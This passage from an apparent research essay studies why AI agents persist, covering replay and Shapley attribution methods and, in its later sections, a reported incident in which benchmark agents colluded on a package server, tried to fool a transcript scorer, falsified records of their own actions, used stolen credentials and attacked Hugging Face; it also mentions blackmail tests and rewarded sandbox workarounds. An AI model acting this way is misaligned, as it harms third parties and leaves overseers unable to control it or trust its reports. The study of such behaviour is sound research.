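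*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser criterion, counting a step as responsible for a failure if any of three replacements leads to success. If a useless replacement had a 27.7% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 62% of the time. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues also re-executed runs on only one of their four benchmarks and used predicted outcomes on the others.

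Full reruns are a poor substitute for replay. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran each task three times at a temperature of 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. These systems failed most of their tasks, so some of the original successes were probably luck. The coding agent's recorded reroute could also have been luck.

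Replay reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three recorded events and 26 points when it reused nine or more. Most of the replays were short, so the average probably understates the advantage of replay for long runs.

### What to change

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a causal model. At step k, the model receives a state s_k, which contains its instructions, its tools and the history so far. It samples an action a_k from the distribution π(· | s_k), and the environment returns a result o_k. At the end of the run, a scoring function gives the outcome y. An intervention sets one of these variables and reruns everything after it. Shah defines five interventions, and the table applies them to the coding agent just after the server fails.

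| Intervention | In the coding agent | What a different outcome would implicate |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the action again | The model picks its next command afresh | Chance |
| Force an action | The tester makes it search the disk | The choice of command |
| Replace a tool result | A neutral message replaces the firewall error | The response to failure |
| Edit the history | The tester deletes "make the program build" | The written instruction |
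| Swap the model | A weaker model takes over from here | The weights |

None of the five interventions alters the scaffold, so a tester interested in persistence needs a sixth, such as switching off the stop hook from that step on.

### Finding the step that mattered

When the tester redraws one action, the model also redraws every later action. For example, the version of the coding agent that ignores its failures gets up to three commands, each with a 10% chance of being the disk search, the only command that can work. Suppose a recorded run tried the server, the mirror and then the disk search, and built the program from the local copy. The table gives the success rate for a restart at each step.

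| Step drawn again | Success rate | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| First command (server) | 27% | −73 points |
| Second command (mirror) | 19% | −81 points |
| Third command (disk search) | 10% | −90 points |
| Build from the local copy | 100% | 0 |

The first two commands contributed nothing to the build, yet resampling either one greatly changes the outcome, because the lucky disk search then has to happen again. Shah addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule correctly picks the disk search.

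The step that the rule selects depends somewhat on the number of continuations. If the final build failed 2% of the time, a tester with 20 continuations would probably miss the failure and pick the disk search, while one with 2,000 would pick the build. It is therefore better to look at the whole column than only at the selected step.

The rule also doesn't show why the model searched the disk. This agent is built to ignore failure, so it rerouted by chance, but the rule would pick the same step for an agent that searched the disk because the mirror had failed. A tester can distinguish the two by replacing the error messages with neutral ones. The agent that ignores failure would still search the disk 10% of the time, while the one that responds to failure should search it less often than before.

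When a failure requires two steps to go wrong, measuring each step's effect separately can overstate their combined effect. Suppose a run fails only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. In a failed run, redrawing one step while the other stays wrong cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step appears to account for 70 percentage points. These add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps removes only 91. Shah divides the joint effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. The exact values here are 45.5 points each. Shah's estimates for such a case were 44 and 45, with about 0 for a third step that had no influence.

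Shah tested both methods only on small artificial models with known answers. That is a sensible first check, but it isn't evidence that the methods are accurate on real agents.

### Dividing success between model and scaffold

The same calculation works for the parts of an agent. A tester restores the coding agent to the moment after the server fails, then continues with either a weak or a strong model, and with either a plain scaffold or one with a retry loop. These are invented success rates:

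| | Plain scaffold | Retry loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model | 40% | 70% |

The strong model in the retry loop does 60 points better than the weak model in the plain scaffold. If the tester upgrades the model first, the model adds 30 points and the loop then adds another 30. If the loop comes first, it adds 20 points and the model then adds 40. The Shapley share of each part is its average over the two orders:

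$$\phi_{\text{model}}=\tfrac12\big[(40-10)+(70-30)\big]=35$$

$$\phi_{\text{scaffold}}=\tfrac12\big[(30-10)+(70-40)\big]=25$$

The shares add up to 60 points. Compared with the weak model in the plain scaffold, the better model alone adds 30 points and the loop alone adds 20. The remaining 10 points appear only when both are present. They are the interaction, 70 − 40 − 30 + 10, and the Shapley method splits them equally between the model and the loop.

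A loop that only provided three independent attempts would produce an interaction of 21 points, because it would raise a 10% chance to 27% and a 40% chance to 78%. The strong model in the example gains less from the loop than it would from three independent attempts, so the interaction is not good evidence that it uses its extra turns well.

The interaction is also hard to measure. With 200 continuations in each cell, the 95% interval for the model's share is 35 ± 6 points, while the interval for the interaction is 10 ± 12 points, which includes zero.

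The shares depend on the baseline, meaning the weak model and plain scaffold that the tester chose for comparison. Suppose the tester had picked a weaker model that succeeds 0% of the time in the plain scaffold and 5% in the loop. The strong model would still succeed 40% and 70% of the time, but its share would be ½[(40 − 0) + (70 − 5)], or 52.5 points, and the loop's share would fall to 17.5. The model's part of the total would rise from 58% to 75%. A statement like "the model accounts for three-quarters of the persistence" is therefore meaningless unless it names the baseline, and publishing all four success rates is more useful.

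Real interactions can be much larger. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 113 software tasks for two models in several scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 13.3% in the open-source scaffold Pi-agent and 44.3% in OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64.6% in Pi-agent and 55.8% in Codex. Moving from Luna in Pi-agent to DeepSeek in Codex gains 42.5 points, of which the Shapley method attributes 31.4 to the model and 11.1 to the scaffold. The interaction is −39.8 points. The scaffold's 11.1 is the average of a 31-point gain for Luna and an 8.8-point loss for DeepSeek, so it doesn't describe the effect on either model. Codex is Luna's native scaffold, which may explain part of the difference. These scores measure overall success rather than success after a blockage.

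### Training data as a third factor

To include training data, the tester needs models that differ only in what they learned from. One way is to fine-tune two copies each of the weak and strong models. In each pair, one copy trains on records that contain recoveries from failure, and the other trains on the same amount of text from runs that went smoothly. Running all four models with both scaffolds gives eight cells. The figures in both columns are invented, and the first column repeats the earlier example.

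| | Without recovery examples | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, plain scaffold | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model, plain scaffold | 40% | 60% |
| Weak model, retry loop | 30% | 42% |
| Strong model, retry loop | 70% | 76% |

Three factors can be added in six orders. Each factor comes first in two of them and last in two, so the first and last rows of the table get a weight of one-third and the middle rows get one-sixth:

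$$\phi_{\text{data}}=\tfrac13(30-10)+\tfrac16(60-40)+\tfrac16(42-30)+\tfrac13(76-70)=14$$

The same method gives 33 points to the model and 19 to the scaffold, and the three shares add up to the full gain of 66. The loop hasn't changed, but the scaffold's share has fallen from 25 points to 19 because the recovery examples provide some of the gain that the loop would otherwise add. Without those examples, the loop adds 20 points for the weak model and 30 for the strong one. With them, it adds 12 and 16.

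The 14 points attributed to data measure only the effect of extra examples, because both copies of each model had already read about failed downloads in pretraining. Whatever the models learned about recovery in pretraining counts towards the model's 33 points. Separating out that learning would require pretraining models from scratch on text with the recoveries removed, which is practical for networks the size of the taxi models but very expensive for large ones.

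It also matters which kinds of blockage the fine-tuning examples show recovery from, so the tester should leave some kinds out entirely, as in the proposed taxi experiment. Even if the examples help with the omitted kinds, the model may have learned only a general habit of trying something else.

With 200 continuations in each of the eight cells, each task needs 1,600. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model can also differ by chance, so the tester should repeat each fine-tuning run several times.

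### When the training data is closed

Most testers can't fine-tune a commercial model on data they choose or see what it was trained on, but they can change how familiar the test looks. For the coding agent, a tester could invent a package tool with its own commands and error messages, describe it in the prompt, and hide the working copy somewhere that real package tools never use.

As with the stop hook, the tester needs the unblocked case for comparison. Suppose the unfamiliar tool lowers success from 95% to 85% when the server works, and from 70% to 35% when a firewall blocks it. The drop is 25 points larger when the server is blocked.

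Even then, the 25 points measure how much the agent's rerouting depends on resemblance to things it has seen, not training data's share of its persistence. The figure is probably too low, because a model can recognise a familiar problem in disguise, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for four of the eight types of renamed planning puzzle. If there is no drop, either the model doesn't rely on familiar cases or it recognised them despite the disguise.

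Newly generated tasks have similar limits. Canale and Soulis generate tasks from a random seed, so a tester can always produce customers, orders and refund cases that no model has seen, but they acknowledge that a model could still learn the generator's structure.

New tasks must also be hard enough that a strong model sometimes fails them, because a blocked task it always solves can't show how much the scaffold or the data helps it. Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures by a fairly strong model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 first attempts at 70 tasks. They found three, and the model recovered from those at least 60% of the time in replays.

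### Open problems

Researchers built these methods to repair failures, and failure is a different outcome from persistence. Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs that reached the step limit, because a single correction can't fix inefficiency. Those may be the most interesting runs for a study of persistence. Canale and Soulis's score also gives credit for any correction that works, regardless of where the trouble began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step can fix the run. A tester who wants to explain rerouting should therefore score both whether the agent finally succeeds and what it does after the blockage, such as trying another method or asking to stop.

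**A restored run may not match the original.** In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose a reporting standard under which anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behavior should freeze the run, change only that part of the history, continue the run, and publish a measurement of how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. They found precedents for every step except publishing that measurement.

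Their own experiment shows why the measurement is needed. They took snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. A tester who compared the copies only with each other would have missed these differences. They arose because the snapshots left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Saving that position removed every difference.

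The final result never changed in that experiment, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. Nobody has measured whether such small differences affect a real model's behaviour. With a model hosted by an outside company, exact repetition may be impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed and got the same reply in 0 of 4 cases from a hosted model, compared with 34 of 34 on a server they controlled. Four calls are few, but the result is a good reason to compare many continuations instead of looking for one exact match.

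**An edited history may not match the model's environment.** Suppose a download from the mirror broke off and left half a file on the disk. If the tester deletes the failed download from the record but leaves the file, the model finds a file that its history doesn't explain. Its reaction may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. The tester has to restart from before the download, or edit both the record and the disk.

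Swapping models has a similar problem, because the weak model inherits commands that look like its own but that it might never have written. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when its source changed but its wording did not. The simplest precaution is to start every cell from the same short record, ideally just the instruction, one failed download and its error message.

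**Persistence attributed to the model doesn't show that the model has a goal.** The model's 35 points in the example could come entirely from skill, such as knowing where package tools keep old copies. A model's stated reasons don't settle whether it has a goal either. *Thought Branches* (2025) applied resampling to the written reasoning of four models in the blackmail test. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models decided to blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more. This is evidence that the statements didn't cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence against a cause inside the network, because a state that produces such a statement may still be there after the statement is removed.

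Replay is a better test of goal-directedness if the tester changes the goal as well as the means of reaching it. The tester could restore the coding agent to the moment after the server fails, replace its instruction with one to report the first failed download and stop, and run all the cells again. If the strong model now stops at once, its 35 points measure how well it carries out whatever the prompt asks for. If it keeps looking for packages in every scaffold, the tester's next step is to remove the record of the failed download.

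## Deployed agents and incident reports

Outside the laboratory, nobody chooses the obstacle in advance or sets up the run so that it can be replayed. When an agent keeps going for longer than anyone expected, investigators have to work out why from the source code, logs and whatever the model wrote as it worked, though in the simplest cases the source code is enough.

### Loops with no limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The researchers' program looked in each project's code for paths that lead back to the same model call or tool call, then checked whether a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout, covered the whole path. This produced 340 candidates, which a language model cut to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for those and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, or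 0.7% of those searched.

The most common failure, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without counting the retries. In 16 cases the loop continued as long as the model kept calling tools, and in 14 a group of agents could keep exchanging messages with no limit on turns.

In one confirmed case, a planner asks a language model for a plan. If the code can't parse the reply, it discards the error and asks again, until it gets a reply it accepts. The model writes one plan per call and never receives the parsing error, so a new plan isn't a response to the failure, and random sampling is enough to make it different. Someone who saw only the series of slightly different plans might well conclude that the agent was refusing to give up on a hard problem.

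Another case is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. A reader of that transcript could think the message came from an impatient user.

Neither system needs a persistent goal to behave this way. The loop repeats the same call until its stopping condition is met, without choosing among different ways to meet it. Developers install retry loops such as Ralph Loop on purpose, whereas here the persistence is a bug. Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code, not by watching the agents run, so the scan doesn't show how often these loops fail to stop in practice. Such failures may be rare if a capable model nearly always produces an acceptable plan on its first attempt.

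### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much harder to explain. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

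Two accounts appeared in August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning.

Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because their flaws couldn't be used to get the flags. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed that a shared server for software packages could also carry messages, and roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer, including falsifying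 the record of their own actions. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found and used other people's Hugging Face credentials, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company's systems.

METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They spent days trying to get around the check because their reading of the paper and their messages to one another had led them to expect it.

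The instructions did not ask for any of this. They told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The scaffold put few other restraints on the agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work, and it used lighter system prompts than in its products. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days.

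### What the agents wrote about their reasons

METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour for recruitment. Each agent could have several:

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
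| Helping peers | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers, and OpenAI also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Stealing answers and studying the scorer could both lead to the same break-in, so the written reasoning is the main evidence for telling them apart.

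That evidence has weaknesses. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. And an agent's stated reason may not be the cause of its action, as resampling the blackmail test showed. Still, the agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes it less likely that they invented the interest in the scorer to look good.

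More than one agent contributed to the four-day effort. One long-running agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but it had inherited its project from an earlier agent with the same task and a smaller budget, which posted its notes for its successor. Some of the persistence therefore came from these notes, which were stored on a server, much as a prompt file carries the task from one iteration of a retry loop to the next.

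Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would give the others information but were likely to ruin their own tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of passing one's own task. One volunteer had concluded that its chances were already gone and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote, "We should obey collective." Their goal could have been the whole group's success, or simply doing what a coordinator asked. An investigator could distinguish these goals by having the coordinator request a sacrifice that helps nobody.

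### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Status on the published evidence | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents had lost the rule against other routes | Largely ruled out | The saved context window at each reroute |
| Chance alone | Ruled out for the joint attack, open for finding the board | Numbers of agents launched, by model and budget |
| A scaffold that kept the agents running | Open | The scaffold's code, and replays with smaller budgets |
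| Messages from other agents | Likely for joining, unlikely for the first moves | Replays with an empty board |
| Training coverage | Well supported | A copy of the model trained without the rewarded workarounds |
| Copied demonstrators | Open | A copy trained without the relevant text |
| A character | Open | Replays with a different character |
| A goal taken from the prompt | Open | Replays with a different instruction |
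| A persistent goal in the weights | Open | Whether the same end survives all of these changes |

During a long run, an agent can lose track of a prohibition when a summary leaves it out. The agents METR described hadn't forgotten the restriction on methods, since METR found that they discussed it extensively and put enormous effort into getting around it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

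OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so a few would probably have found the server by chance, even if they ignored every failure. If there were 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be only 6%. METR obtained most of its transcripts by searching for signs of the board, so the transcripts don't show how the other agents behaved. But chance doesn't explain why hundreds of agents divided up the work and built on one another's results for days.

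Failure also seems to have mattered at the start. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. This is close to a varying-means test with a comparison group, except that agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave before they found the board.

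Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, which could mean that they were more determined or only that they had more opportunities. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding the board would have about a 10% chance of finding it within 10 hours and a 63% chance within 100. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives models trained for long tasks more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had paused access to one such model after seeing failures during limited internal use that its earlier tests had missed. The post treats persistence as a trait of the model, but the argument about opportunity would also apply to a model that a scaffold kept running.

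**Messages from other agents.** Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined the attack. One explained: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the trading experiments, in which models that took over a drifting agent's record often continued the drift. But peer influence doesn't explain the first post, since the agent that founded the main board did so after deciding that its own task was impossible.

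Pretraining text depicts many hackers who share exploits and help their friends, and some agents wrote as if they had joined such a group. One began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The published evidence is not enough to tell whether that persona guided the agents' actions or only how they described them.

### How much the model's training contributed

OpenAI's findings are strong evidence that much of the agents' persistence came from training. The company had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this prototype, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

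The behaviour also appeared well before ExploitGym. In May, during training, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed because it had no internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server. A few days later, another agent left a note on the same server asking for a missing file. Neither task involved hacking or a scorer that checked for a particular flaw.

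Training rewarded some of these workarounds. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time directly, and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the main model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of training with an official collaboration tool, and that reward then reinforced it.

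The agents in the attack were therefore using methods close to those that had worked in training, sometimes on the same kind of server. Their instructions did not call for this and explicitly prohibited other routes to the flag. If the agents' behavior had come entirely from the prompt, they should have followed that rule too.

A later OpenAI experiment provides some evidence against attributing the behavior mostly to the model's weights. It measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. The weights may still dispose the model to break out, but the prompt and scaffold seem to strongly influence whether it does. The result is preliminary, and because the experiment changed the prompt and scaffold together, it doesn't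 separate their effects. It also measured break-ins rather than persistence, and an agent could work just as long and try just as many methods while staying within its limits.

The 95% share depends on how many agents ran on each model and for how long, so it is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it looks. If OpenAI gave the research model most of the runs or the largest budgets, that model would account for most of the attack even if GPT-5.6 Sol were equally inclined to join. METR also says that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, and links to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as support. The habit may therefore be a common result of how companies train and test agents rather than specific to one model.

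OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers to coincide. That seems a fair account of why it happened in July, but the workarounds in May suggest that impossible tasks and persistent models were enough to make the agents look for another route. On the published evidence, much of the agents' persistence and their wider choice of methods came from training. It is less clear that training gave them a goal of their own. A learned habit of trying anything that might satisfy a checker would produce the same record if the task came from the prompt and the idea of the checker came from the paper.

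In a few episodes, agents do seem to have chosen means to an end. The long-running coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs its group was attacking. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Another agent deleted its own planned tampering minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Both behaviors would be unlikely if the agents were only repeating what they had started, but they fit a goal held in the weights and one held in the context window equally well.

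### What investigators can and can't learn from an incident

An incident report can establish what agents knew and the order in which they tried things. The transcripts showed that the agents had not forgotten the rule, and that outsiders were wrong to think they only wanted answers. Incident reports are much less useful for measuring dispositions, because investigators study cases where something went wrong and rarely have as many records from agents that faced the same obstacle and stopped. METR did find one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. The proportion of such agents among all those launched would be better evidence about the model than any number of transcripts from those that joined.

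The records can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contain actions that the agents had falsified, though every case it found was a small test. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, ideally with independent researchers.

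Counterfactual replay could go further if OpenAI allowed controlled access to the model. Investigators could restart an agent in an isolated copy of the environment, from just before it first saw the board. They could empty the board in one version and, in another, change the instruction to give full marks for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. The second version is the same test as telling the coding agent to report the first failed download and stop. Investigators should also run GPT-5.6 Sol from the same starting points, with the same budget, to see how much of the behavior depends on the research model's training.

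A frozen board would work only for the first few steps, since other agents replied on the real one. Later steps would need simulated peers or a fresh group of agents, and each of the many continuations would need its own group.
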